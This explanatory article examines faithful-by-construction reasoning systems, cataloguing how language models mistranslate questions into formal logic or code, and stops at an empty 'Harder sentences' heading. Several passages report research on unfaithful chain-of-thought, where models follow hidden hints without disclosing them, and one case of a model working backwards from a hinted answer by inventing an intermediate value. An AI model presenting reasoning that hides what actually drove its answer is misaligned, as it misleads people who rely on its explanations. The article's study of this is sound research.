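# Translation from natural language to formal code as the unverified step in faithful-by-construction reasoning

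## What does a translate-then-execute system guarantee?

A translate-then-execute system answers a question in two stages. First, a language model translates the question into formal text, such as a Python program, a list of logical axioms or the statement of a theorem. Researchers in mathematics and logic also call this translation autoformalization. Then a deterministic program, such as a Python interpreter or a proof checker, computes the answer from that text. The formal text is the formalization, and the program that runs or checks it is the solver. Some researchers describe such systems as faithful by construction because the answer comes only from executing the formalization. That description is accurate for the execution stage, but nothing in the basic design checks whether the language model's formalization means what the question meant.

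### The defect in ordinary chain-of-thought

When a user asks a language model to think step by step, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought, before it gives an answer. This often raises accuracy, and the steps look like an explanation. But the model generates both the steps and the answer by predicting what text comes next, so nothing forces them to agree. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) aims to fix this. In one of its examples, the model works through a maths problem and then answers 0, which appears nowhere in its working.

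A reader can spot a mismatch like that one, but it is harder to tell when the steps lead to the answer without having produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence that this happens. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues wrote multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option for every example question was in the same position, say B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on new questions and wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one suite of tasks. Chen and colleagues put the answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

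These rates come from models that have since been replaced, and the method is disputed. Barez and colleagues themselves cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of when models depend on their written steps, summarises the behavioural work as showing that reasoning models do better than others but are far from perfect. The defect exists, but its size is uncertain. It matters because researchers rely on these texts. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and in 21.7% of them a central claim relied on the chain as an account of what the model had computed.

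Even if the written steps are the ones the model actually used, one step may not entail the next. *Prove What You Can* (2026) makes this point about natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from some premises, contradicts them, or does neither. A single unsound or missing step can change the label, and a model can also reach the right label for the wrong reasons.

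### Two designs that hand the deduction to a solver

Lyu and colleagues responded with Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a system that gets the final answer from a deterministic solver instead of the model. In the translation stage, the model breaks the question into simpler sub-questions, writes each one as a comment in English, and under each comment writes formal code that answers it. In the problem-solving stage, the solver executes the code and returns the result.

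The formal language depends on the task. For school mathematics it is Python. For questions that need several facts in combination it is either Python or Datalog, a small logic language in which the writer states facts and rules and an engine derives further facts from them. For household robot tasks it is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL file describes a starting situation, a goal, and the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. (A fourth domain, family relationships in short stories, uses logical expressions and a simple rule engine.)

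The design also improved accuracy. It beat ordinary chain-of-thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with a relative gain of 21.4% on the family-relationship task. The solver accounts for much of this improvement. When the researchers kept the same prompts but let the model state the answer itself, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, dropped by 50.8 points. On the robot planning task, however, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without the solver, so the solver doesn't help on every task.

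Logic-LM, which Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, introduced a few months later, applies the same idea to logic puzzles and has three stages. In problem formulation, a language model translates the problem and the question into a symbolic language. In symbolic reasoning, a solver computes a symbolic answer. In result interpretation, either a fixed rule or a language model turns that symbolic answer back into English. The system uses four formal languages, each with its own solver:

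| Kind of problem | Solver | A sentence | Its formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from facts and rules | Pyke | If the circuit is complete and has the light bulb in it, the bulb glows. | Complete(Circuit, True) ∧ Has(Circuit, LightBulb) → Glowing(LightBulb, True) |
| First-order logic | Prover9 | If a Netflix show is popular, Karen will binge-watch it. | ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x)) |
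| Constraint satisfaction | python-constraint | The blue book is to the right of the yellow book. | `blue_book > yellow_book` |
| Analytical reasoning | Z3 | Gombarick and Lha will be trained in the same field. | `trained(Gombarick) == trained(Lha)` |

Other systems of the period each used one general language. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) groups Faithful Chain-of-Thought with SatLM, which writes every problem as a satisfiability problem, and LINC, which writes every problem in first-order logic.

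The Karen example uses first-order logic, which has predicates for properties and relations (Popular, BingeWatch); connectives such as "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔); and two quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Prover9 takes premises written as such formulas and determines whether a conclusion is true, false or undetermined given those premises. The example comes from a puzzle in which Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it, and does not download *Black Mirror*, which is a Netflix show. Prover9 mechanically derives, in a few steps, that she does not binge-watch *Black Mirror* and therefore that it is not popular.

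Z3 is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. It checks whether a set of formulas, which may involve whole numbers, real numbers, arrays or strings, can all be true together. It returns "sat" if they can, "unsat" if they can't, and "unknown" if the problem is too hard for it to decide. To test whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, a system can give Z3 the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If Z3 returns "unsat", the conclusion follows, because the premises can't all be true while it is false.

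Lean is a proof assistant that mathematicians use for theorems. A Lean file contains a formal statement and a formal proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. The statement and the proof can come from different sources. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) sets a task in which a system receives a proposition from Euclid, with its statement already written in Lean, and Euclid's proof in ordinary language. The system has to supply only the formal proof. The kernel checks that proof against whatever statement is in the file and has no access to the English version of the proposition.

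### The guarantee and its condition

Write x for the question in natural language, T for the translation and S for the solver. (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses similar notation for solver-based reasoning.) The formalization is f = T(x) and the answer is a = S(f). If the solver works correctly, then:

- a follows from f.

For a Python program, "follows" means that running f yields a. For a set of axioms, it means that f entails a. The user, however, asked about x, and to get from f back to x the argument needs another premise:

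- If a follows from f, **and f means what x means**, then a follows from x.

The design supplies the first half of that condition and leaves the second half to the language model.

An example from the Faithful Chain-of-Thought paper makes this concrete. Rob takes 2 hours over a task, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time. How long does Royce take? A correct program converts Rob's time to minutes, doubles it, and adds 40:

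2 × 120 + 40 = 280

Now suppose the model attaches "double" to the wrong quantity. It adds the 40 minutes first and doubles the sum:

(120 + 40) × 2 = 320

The second program is valid Python. It runs without an error or a warning, and the interpreter does the arithmetic correctly. The answer 320 follows from this program exactly as 280 follows from the other one. The program also gives a complete and true account of how the system arrived at 320, which was by adding 40 to 120 and multiplying by 2. Its only fault is that it does a different calculation from the one the question described.

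The English comments in the code don't automatically help here, because a Python interpreter skips them. The line that computes 320 would still do so under a comment reading "double Rob's time, then add 40 minutes". A reader who trusted that comment would understand the question correctly but still accept a wrong answer.

The condition is stricter than necessary for a correct answer, because a formalization can differ in meaning from its source and still give the right result by luck. The Karen puzzle seems to contain an example. GPT-4 translated "If and only if Karen binge-watches a Netflix show, she will download it" as ∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x)). On the natural reading, the sentence is only about Netflix shows, but the formula also implies that Karen downloads nothing else. If the puzzle also said that she downloads a podcast, Prover9 could derive that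 the podcast is a Netflix show. The difference doesn't affect the question about *Black Mirror*, which the system correctly answers "false".

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, give an even smaller example, in which someone reverses a single comparison from > to <. Z3 returns "sat" for both versions although they are not equivalent. It can detect the difference if it compares the two formal texts with each other. Singh and colleagues take a reference translation s\* for each problem and use Z3 to check whether a candidate s can be true while s\* is false, and whether s\* can be true while s is false. If both verdicts are "unsat", the two are logically equivalent. But this requires s\*, which a system answering a new question doesn't have. The test also establishes only agreement with the reference, which may itself capture the source imperfectly, as the researchers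 acknowledge. No solver can run the same test against x, because x is in English.

Both 2023 papers acknowledge the condition. Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Their system, Logic-LM, includes a self-refiner that sends the solver's error messages back to the model for another attempt, but they note that this turns invalid formulations into valid ones without making them correct. Lyu and colleagues call the translation stage opaque, but their abstract says, less carefully, that the two-stage design "guarantees that the reasoning chain provides a faithful explanation of the final answer". This is true of the step from code to answer, but a hurried reader could easily take it to cover the step from question to code as well.

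Pan and colleagues' results show the condition failing in practice. On PrOntoQA, a synthetic test of deduction, every formulation that GPT-4 wrote ran, but only 83.2% of the answers were right. The same model with ordinary chain-of-thought scored 98.79%. The solver is deterministic, so unless the engine missed some derivations, most of those errors must have come from translation. On ProofWriter, a similar test with more natural wording, Logic-LM scored 79.66% against 68.11% for chain-of-thought. In a comparison by difficulty, its advantage grew from 7.1% on problems that needed no chaining of rules to 39.4% on the deepest. The solver seems to remove errors of deduction, which accumulate as the chain gets longer, while the translation introduces errors of its own.

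Two more features of Logic-LM narrow the guarantee. First, when a formulation contains a grammar error and will not run, the system falls back on ordinary chain-of-thought. On AR-LSAT, a set of analytical puzzles from the American law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulations ran (39.8% after self-refinement). Without self-refinement, then, about two thirds of the answers had no guarantee, and the overall accuracy figure combines them with the answers that did. Second, the system's third stage interprets the solver's result. A fixed rule that maps "entailed" to "true" is harmless, but when a language model puts the result into words, it adds a second step that no solver checks.

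Newer systems have the same limit. Singh and colleagues, five of whom work at Amazon Web Services, call the guarantee "powerful but conditional". *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese reasoning benchmark, gets its reference answers by executing formal translations. Two models translated each problem independently, followed by several layers of auditing and a review by human experts. The paper still states that correct execution does not guarantee that an answer reflects the original text, because two translators can misread it in the same way.

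### Two meanings of "faithful"

Much of the confusion about these systems comes from the word "faithful", which researchers use for two different relations.

A translation is faithful when the formalization f means what the question x means. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for formalizing mathematical reasoning, defines faithfulness for single steps. A step asserts a conclusion from some assumptions, and a faithful formalization must encode the same claim, including any mistakes. If a student argues that a > b and b > c and therefore c > a, the faithful formalization is a claim that cannot be proved. A translator that corrected the conclusion to a > c would make the statement provable, but the translation would be unfaithful. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* applies a stricter standard to whole proofs, whose formal steps must follow the sentences of the original in order and under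 the same assumptions. A Lean proof that takes another route can fail this standard and still be a valid proof of the right theorem.

An explanation has process faithfulness if its stated reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Barez and colleagues break this into four conditions. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps. The explanation must be complete, leaving out no critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound, although they apply this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

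Either of the two can hold without the other. In the program that yields 320, changing the 40 to 50 changes the result to 340, so the step is relevant. The result depends on the code, and the code leaves out nothing that affects the result. The program passes as an account of the computation from f to a, but it fails as a translation of the question about Royce. Conversely, a model might write "2 × 120 + 40 = 280" in an ordinary chain-of-thought when it had memorized the answer from its training data. It has read the question correctly, but the steps it shows are not the reason for its answer.

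Even the process guarantee covers only part of the computation from x to f to a, because f explains how a was produced but not how the model got from x to f. The program contains no trace of why the model wrote (120 + 40) × 2, and in this sense the translation stage is opaque. The influences that distort ordinary chain-of-thought could in principle act there too. Barez and colleagues cite a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model invented an intermediate value of 0.8 so that its derivation would end at 4, and an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. A model could choose the lines of a program in the same way, and the solver would still execute them.

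## How can a translation run without error and still be wrong?

A solver checks whether a formula is grammatical, not whether it matches the original sentence. If a model writes P ∧→ Q, with two connectives in a row, Prover9 reports an error and stops. *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a translator that writes ∃x (Man(x) → Mortal(x)) for "All men are mortal". This formula is grammatical, but it means only that at least one thing is either mortal or not a man, so any object that is not a man, such as a teapot, makes it true. Prover9 parses the formula and returns an answer derived from it.

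A small example will show what such errors do. Suppose a question has three premises, "Every member who pays is insured", "Ana is a member" and "Ana pays", and asks whether Ana is insured. A correct formalization is:

- ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x) → Insured(x))
- Member(ana)
- Pays(ana)
- To prove: Insured(ana)

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) uses a common rule for turning proofs into answers. The answer is "true" if the axioms prove the conclusion, "false" if they prove its negation, and "uncertain" if they prove neither. Here the solver substitutes Ana for x, finds both conditions among the facts, and returns "true".

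### Four kinds of error

Kim and colleagues sort unfaithful formalizations into four groups: wrong content, invented axioms, omissions and contradictions. (Their own label for wrong content is "mistranslation", although all four are mistranslations in the ordinary sense.)

Wrong content means that a premise has a formula but part of the formula is wrong. Most of the types in this group are older than language models. They come from Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues (2008), in *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic*, who studied students translating twenty English sentences for a logic course. From a close reading of 296 wrong answers the researchers drew up 45 types of error. Structural errors change the shape of a formula, connective errors put one connective in place of another, and atomic errors use the wrong predicate, the wrong name or the wrong number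 of arguments. A program then sorted the full collection of 148,681 wrong translations, and could classify about 85% of them. (Kim and colleagues give the size of the collection as 604,000, which does not match the study.)

The students' most frequent error, at 25.86% of the total, was to reverse an implication. Applied to the insurance rule, it gives:

∀x (Insured(x) → Member(x) ∧ Pays(x))

This is a correct translation of a different sentence with nearly the same words, "Only members who pay are insured". The solver returns "uncertain" for Ana because the reversed rule states what follows if someone is insured, and whether Ana is insured is the question to be answered.

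Word order seems to be one cause of reversed conditionals. To translate "c is to the right of a, provided it is small" as Small(c) → RightOf(c, a), the translator has to swap the clauses. In the analysis, reversals made up 66% of the solutions for sentences of this kind, against 43% where the English order could stay, though the comparison rests on only twelve sentences and is barely significant. Students make the same mistake in algebra. Barker-Plummer and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in which 37% of 150 calculus-level students, asked to write an equation for "There are six times as many students as professors", made a reversal of the form 6S = P. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (Killich, Vehlken and colleagues, 2026) reports that students in recent coursework often translate "Bob only goes if Celine does" as C → B instead of B → C.

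The other types of wrong content are easy to produce from the same rule:

| What is wrong | Faulty rule | Is Ana insured? |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x) ∧ Insured(x)) | true |
| Negation | ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x) → ¬Insured(x)) | false |
| Quantifier | ∃x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x) → Insured(x)) | uncertain |
| Scope | (∀x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x))) → ∀x Insured(x) | uncertain |
| Predicate | ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x) → Invited(x)) | uncertain |

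The formula with the wrong connective means that everything in existence is an insured member who pays, yet it still yields the right answer. The formula with the wrong scope means that if everybody is a paying member then everybody is insured, so it doesn't show that Ana is insured unless everybody is a paying member. A translator can also write the wrong name, or put the right names in the wrong order, as one student did by translating "b is smaller than a" as Larger(b, a). *Evaluating LLMs Capabilities at Natural Language to Logic Translation* (Brunello, Ferrarese and colleagues, 2024) uses the dataset containing that answer to compare students with two small language models. Both models did better than the students on sentences with "only if" and far worse on sentences with "at least". There were few sentences of each kind, but it would be rash to assume that the same things are hard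 for models and people.

Kim and colleagues cite Thatikonda and colleagues, who classified the errors of language models, for the confusion of ∀ with ∃. Thatikonda and colleagues also describe an error that can arise only when a text has several sentences. A model may translate one sentence with the predicate High and another with the predicate Low, and a solver treats these as two unrelated symbols. In the insurance example, a rule about Pays(x) and a fact HasPaid(ana) would each look fine alone. Together they give "uncertain", because no formula links HasPaid to Pays.

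An invented axiom is one that no premise supports. The crudest kind is the conclusion itself. If the translation adds Insured(ana) to the axioms, the solver returns "true" with a one-line proof that uses only the new axiom. In Ana's case, the correct axioms already entail Insured(ana), so adding it doesn't change what follows from them, and even a test of logical equivalence against a reference translation would pass the enlarged set. But if the question left out "Ana pays", the premises would no longer support the conclusion. The right answer would be "uncertain", but a formalization that contains Insured(ana) would still give "true".

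A model can also add true statements that the source text doesn't contain. In *Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) describe a model that was translating a puzzle about integers and, without being told to, added a rule defining even numbers by division by 2. The rule is correct, but puzzles of this kind often have deliberately false premises, so true background knowledge can give the wrong answer.

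Omissions come in two forms. The translator can leave out a whole premise, such as "Ana pays", or it can leave out a condition inside a premise:

∀x (Member(x) → Insured(x))

Now the solver returns "true" without using the fact that Ana pays. This error is easy to overlook. The worked example in Thatikonda and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o translates "Young, green people are rough" into two rules, that young people are rough and that green people are rough. Each rule omits one of the sentence's two conditions.

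The last group is contradiction. Suppose the translator adds ¬Pays(ana) to the correct axioms, perhaps because it has misread a later sentence. The solver can then prove that Ana is insured exactly as before, and it can also prove that she isn't:

1. Ana pays. (axiom)
2. Ana pays, or Ana is not insured. (from 1, because an "or" needs only one true side)
3. Ana does not pay. (axiom)
4. Ana is not insured. (from 2 and 3)

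The same argument would work with any other sentence in place of "Ana is not insured", so the axioms prove everything, which logicians call explosion. A system that tries to prove the conclusion first will answer "true", and one that tries to prove the negation first will answer "false". Z3 returns "unsat" here whatever conclusion it is testing, because the premises cannot all be true even without the negated conclusion.

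Kim and colleagues list invention, omission and contradiction as their own additions because, they say, the earlier studies looked at one sentence at a time. That is true of the students' exercise, but Thatikonda and colleagues had models translate several premises together with a conclusion. Earlier work also had some similar categories. McGinness and Baumgartner had one for knowledge that the model brings in itself, and *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) listed inconsistency among axioms as a class of error. A contradiction can also come from the source text. In FOLIO, a collection of short reasoning problems with first-order formulas by human annotators, one story says that James works in the lab and then that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job, so a faithful formalization of it has to be contradictory.

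These labels describe how a formula differs from a chosen reference, but they don't identify what caused the error. Barker-Plummer and colleagues illustrate this with the answer Tet(a) ∨ FrontOf(a, d), where the reference is Tet(a) → FrontOf(a, d). The student may have confused "or" with "if", or may have intended ¬Tet(a) ∨ FrontOf(a, d), which is also correct, and forgotten the ¬. The researchers classified errors by their visible form because they decided that classifying them by cause would be too subjective.

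### Stronger and weaker axioms

An error's effect on the answer depends less on how the error is classified than on whether it makes the axioms stronger or weaker than the premises. If we add a second person to the example, Bo, who is a member but does not pay, the formalization gains Member(bo) and ¬Pays(bo). The correct answer for Bo is "uncertain", because under the premises members who pay are insured, but other members may or may not be.

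| Axioms | Is Ana insured? | Is Bo insured? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | true | uncertain |
| Implication reversed | uncertain | false |
| Payment condition dropped | true | true |
| Insured(ana) added | true | uncertain |
| ¬Pays(ana) added | both "true" and "false" provable | both "true" and "false" provable |

Call one set of axioms A′ stronger than another set A if A′ entails every axiom in A but A does not entail every axiom in A′. Any proof from A can then be rebuilt from A′, by first deriving the axioms of A and then continuing as before. In symbols, with Cn(A) for the set of everything that A entails:

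- if A′ is stronger than A, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(A′).

Strengthening the axioms can add provable conclusions but never remove one. If the correct answer was "true", it stays provable, but an "uncertain" may become an unwarranted "true" or "false". Weakening the axioms can turn a "true" into "uncertain" but leaves an "uncertain" unchanged. Neither change alone can turn "true" into "false" as long as the axioms remain consistent. In the extreme case, strengthening makes the axioms contradictory, and every sentence of the language becomes provable.

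Errors in the same one of the four groups can have opposite effects, as the two forms of omission show. A missing premise weakens the axioms, so if the translator leaves out "Ana pays", the solver returns "uncertain". Leaving out a condition strengthens them, because the rule then applies to more people. "All members are insured" implies "all members who pay are insured", but not the reverse. An over-wide quantifier also strengthens the axioms. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* warns that an axiom that is false in the real world, such as "all animals are mammals", can make a proof succeed.

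The reversed rule is neither stronger nor weaker than the correct one, so it can both block valid conclusions and allow invalid ones. The solver can no longer prove that Ana is insured. Under the reversed rule, anyone insured must pay, so the solver also infers that Bo is not insured, which doesn't follow from the original premises. Putting ¬ in front of Insured(x) in the correct rule also produces a rule that is neither stronger nor weaker, and it changes the answer for Ana from "true" to "false".

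The effect on the statement that the solver has to prove is the opposite of the effect on axioms, because a weaker statement is easier to prove. If the translator turned the question about Bo into Member(bo) ∨ Insured(bo), the solver would return "true" from correct premises. Engineers face this problem when they translate a machine's requirements into a formula and then check the machine against it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists the faults in a set of failed translations into a logic for statements about time. The most common fault, with 32 instances, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 instances, the formula could be true while the system was violating the requirement, so a check against it could pass a faulty machine.

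The argument also assumes a solver that can return "uncertain". Logic programs often run under a closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the program cannot prove as false. If such a program omits "Ana pays", the answer changes from "true" to "false". McGinness and Baumgartner point out that a missing rule then adds negative conclusions as well as removing positive ones. They repaired only the syntax of 440 failed model-written programs and ran them both ways. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that were correct, was 0.57 under an open-world assumption and 0.16 under a closed-world one. Part of that gap is probably due to selection, since the programs had already failed under a closed-world solver.

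### Right answers from wrong translations

The rule without the payment condition gives the right answer for Ana and every other member who pays. It fails only for someone like Bo. Someone who tested the system only on Ana would see a valid proof and a correct answer, and would have no reason to suspect that the formalization had dropped a third of the rule.

Axioms that are too strong still give the right answer when that answer is "true", because they prove everything the correct axioms prove. Axioms that are too weak likewise give the right answer when it is "uncertain", because they prove nothing that the correct axioms don't. In the FOLIO validation set that Kim and colleagues used, the answer is "uncertain" for 69 of the 203 problems, so a translator that wrote down no premises would get about a third of the answers right.

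Kim and colleagues found an example in DeepSeek-R1's output. The premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. A faithful formalization needs a further rule that connects winning at a place with winning at an event held there. The model instead translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was therefore trivial, and the answer, "true", matched the label. The researchers classify this as an omission, though it could equally count as a wrong predicate.

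A wrong translation can also produce the right answer. McGinness and Baumgartner assembled an example from actual puzzles and model outputs in which the premises are "Each integer is not fruity" and "Wren is an integer", and the question is whether Wren is not fruity. The program encodes the first premise as "whatever is fruity is an integer", which reverses the rule and drops the "not". In first-order logic, the program doesn't determine whether Wren is fruity. Under a closed-world assumption, it should give the correct answer, because nothing in it implies that anything is fruity. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which checks models' reasoning step by step with a theorem prover, describes a similar case, in which a chain of steps proves an unrelated conclusion that happens to have the same truth value as the right one.

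Researchers nevertheless use correct answers as a filter for correct translations. To build training data, Thatikonda and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 15,000 problems from ProofWriter, ran the results through Prover9, and kept the 10,424 whose answers matched the known labels. They describe this step as a way to ensure that the translations are correct, though they call the result "silver-standard" rather than gold. The filter removes translations that lead to a wrong answer, but it keeps a rule with a missing condition whenever the omission doesn't change the answer. A model trained on the data then learns from that rule as if it were right.

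## How often do language models mistranslate?

As the example of Ana's insurance showed, a test that checks only final answers misses every mistranslation that happens to give the right one. Such a test can still give a minimum for the mistranslation rate if the answer key is correct and the solver is both sound (it proves only what follows from the formalization) and complete (it proves everything that follows). Under those conditions, a faithful formalization always produces the answer in the key, so any wrong answer must come from a mistranslation.

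### Wrong answers as a lower bound

Write m for the share of questions that a model mistranslates, w for the share that it answers wrongly, and h for the share where a mistranslation gives the right answer anyway. Then:

- m = w + h, so m ≥ w.

In Pan and colleagues' PrOntoQA test, 16.8% of the answers were wrong. If their solver was complete, GPT-4 mistranslated at least that share of the questions.

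The true mistranslation rate, m, exceeds the minimum, w, by an amount that depends on how often a mistranslation still gives the right answer. If that happens with probability c, then w = m(1 − c), so m = w / (1 − c). On true-or-false questions like PrOntoQA's, if mistranslations gave random answers, c would be one half and the true rate would be 33.6%, twice the minimum. With five options per question, random answers would put the true rate only a quarter above the minimum. But the answers a mistranslation gives are not random. The insurance rule without its payment condition is right about every member who pays, so c can be close to 1 on one set of questions and close to 0 on another. To measure c, somebody has to read the translations behind the right answers.

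The bound fails when a faithful formalization can be marked wrong, for example because the solver ran out of time. No program can decide, for every set of first-order formulas, whether a conclusion follows, so systems usually give the solver a time limit. Timeouts hardly matter for PrOntoQA, where the theorem prover that McGinness and Baumgartner used settled each entailment in under a second, but they could matter for harder problems.

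The other cause is the answer key. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, give the premise "People like Mark love bbq" and ask whether Mark is not human. Any reader knows that Mark is human, but the text doesn't state it, so a solver can't derive it from a faithful formalization. A faithful translation therefore loses marks if the key relies on common sense. Keys can also be wrong. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, cite an estimate that about 11% of FOLIO's original validation set contains errors. Keys produced by executing other translations, as in *HyperLogic*, can carry over an ambiguity that the translators overlooked.

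If the solver fails on faithful formalizations for a share t of the questions, and the key is wrong for a share k, the bound becomes:

- m ≥ w − t − k.

With a wrong-answer rate of 17.5% and an 11% error rate in the key, only 6.5% of the questions would have to be mistranslations.

### What people found behind right answers

Scoring only answers misses incorrect reasoning chains that still reach the correct answer. Lyu and colleagues asked people to judge whether the chains were correct in cases where Faithful Chain-of-Thought had answered correctly. The annotators approved over 90% of the chains for school mathematics and for robot planning, 88.0% for CLUTRR (the family-relationship task) and 87.9% for Date Understanding, where the model has to work out a date from a short text. They approved only 66.7% for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

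Mistranslations probably produced fewer than a third of the right answers on StrategyQA. Many of the "incorrect" verdicts were annotators' mistakes. The questions also leave out the facts needed to answer them, so the model has to supply them. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, for example, the model supplies a density of about 0.75 g/cm³ for an apple and 1 for water, then writes both numbers into a Datalog program. A chain with a false density would be incorrect, but the model wouldn't have mistranslated the question, which contains no densities.

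Even so, the order of the results makes sense. A faulty program has a good chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and Codex, the OpenAI model that wrote the chains, was weak at Datalog. CLUTRR has many possible answers, so faulty programs should be right by chance less often there, and annotator mistakes may account for a good part of its 12%. Codex is long obsolete, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The choice of sample is still good, because h can't be estimated from only the chains behind wrong answers.

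### Errors behind wrong answers

In December 2023, McGinness and Baumgartner classified the errors behind wrong answers. They generated PrOntoQA problems in the hardest setting, with distractor statements and premises that contradict real-world knowledge, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro translate them into logic programs. Because PrOntoQA builds its sentences from templates, they could write a grammar that parses all of them into first-order logic. They then used a theorem prover to check each line of the model's program against the grammar's output.

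They distinguish two kinds of error in programs that run. A shallow error can be repaired without looking at the question, for example when one rule uses the predicate "cats" and the others use "cat". A deep error, such as a reversed implication or a missing "not", shows up only when somebody compares the program with the question. The averages per 100 problems, with one worked example in the prompt, were:

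| Model | Problems with errors | Shallow errors | Deep errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24.3 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 32.7 | 16.7 | 27.7 |

McGinness and Baumgartner write that shallow errors were the most common type for all three models, but their counts support this only for GPT-4. The two weaker models' errors were mostly in the logic. Without the worked example, those two models made errors in more problems (34.3 and 43.3), while GPT-4 stayed at 6.0. Over 80% of the problems with errors had at least one error of meaning, and errors that stopped a program from parsing were much rarer.

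These figures are minimums. McGinness and Baumgartner define a semantic error as one that parses but gives an incorrect output, and their totals match the number of wrong answers. They therefore don't count a program that reverses a rule but still gets the right answer, which could happen often on a true-or-false test. The study supports the other half of the lower-bound argument, though. When the researchers used their grammar to repair the programs, accuracy rose to 98% for GPT-3.5, 99.5% for GPT-4 and 96% for Gemini Pro, so nearly all the wrong answers had come from the translation.

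### The same problems in three formal languages

Lam and colleagues gave the same problems to the same models and changed only the solver, and therefore the language the model had to write. They tested four models with Z3, Prover9 and Pyke on six versions of ProofWriter, on PrOntoQA and on FOLIO, with 200 problems in each set. Unlike Logic-LM, their systems had no retry or fallback, so a formalization that failed to run produced no answer. Errors that the solver reports can therefore be separated from those it doesn't.

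Pyke has no built-in "either … or", so it couldn't take the FOLIO problems. On the other 1,400, the percentages for GPT-4o convert to these counts:

| Solver | Did not run | Ran, wrong answer | Ran, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 291 | 5 | 1,104 |
| Prover9 | 28 | 10 | 1,362 |
| Pyke | 2 | 201 | 1,197 |

More formalizations ran in Pyke than in Z3 or Prover9, but Pyke gave 201 wrong answers without any warning, compared with 5 from Z3 and 10 from Prover9. Z3 rejected about a fifth of what GPT-4o wrote, and almost everything it accepted led to the right answer.

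Some of the 201 may not be mistranslations. Pyke is an engine for rule-based expert systems and accepts a narrower language than the other two, so it may fail to derive some valid conclusions. Lam and colleagues don't separate these failures from mistranslations. But all of Pyke's wrong answers came from ProofWriter. On PrOntoQA, GPT-4o and Pyke got all 200 problems right. This suggests that Pyke can handle that benchmark, and that Logic-LM's 16.8% error rate there came from GPT-4's translations.

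Other models had trouble with other formal languages. On the versions of ProofWriter that allow "unknown" as an answer, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote Prover9 formulas that ran but gave a wrong answer for 24.3% of the problems. When it translated the same English sentences for Z3, the figure was 2%.

Lam and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the share of formalizations that run in Prover9 and the share of right answers, and they take this as a sign that translations that run tend to be correct. Because the correlation is across combinations of model and dataset, it means that a model that writes more runnable formulas on a dataset also tends to get more answers right there. This is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether a particular formula that ran is correct.

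FOLIO, whose problems people wrote in natural English about real subjects, was harder. Of GPT-4o's 200 formalizations for Prover9, 168 ran and 35 of those gave a wrong answer, which is 17.5% of all the problems, or 20.8% of those that ran. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't raise accuracy, which was 66.5% with one example and 62% with four. Part of the difficulty was choosing predicates. For example, GPT-4o split "Eastern wild turkey" into Eastern(x) and WildTurkey(x), although "Eastern" alone has no meaning there.

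One of the errors that Lam and colleagues describe may not be an error. GPT-3.5 translated "Marvin cannot be from Earth and from Mars" as Not(And(FromEarth(marvin), FromMars(marvin))). This formula rules out only that Marvin is from both planets, which is a natural reading of the sentence. The researchers reject it because they mistakenly take it to entail that he is from neither. Their proposed correction, an exclusive "or", would add that he must be from one of the two. If researchers can misread a formula this short, counts of mistranslations that rely on human judgment are also subject to error.

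### Harder sentences

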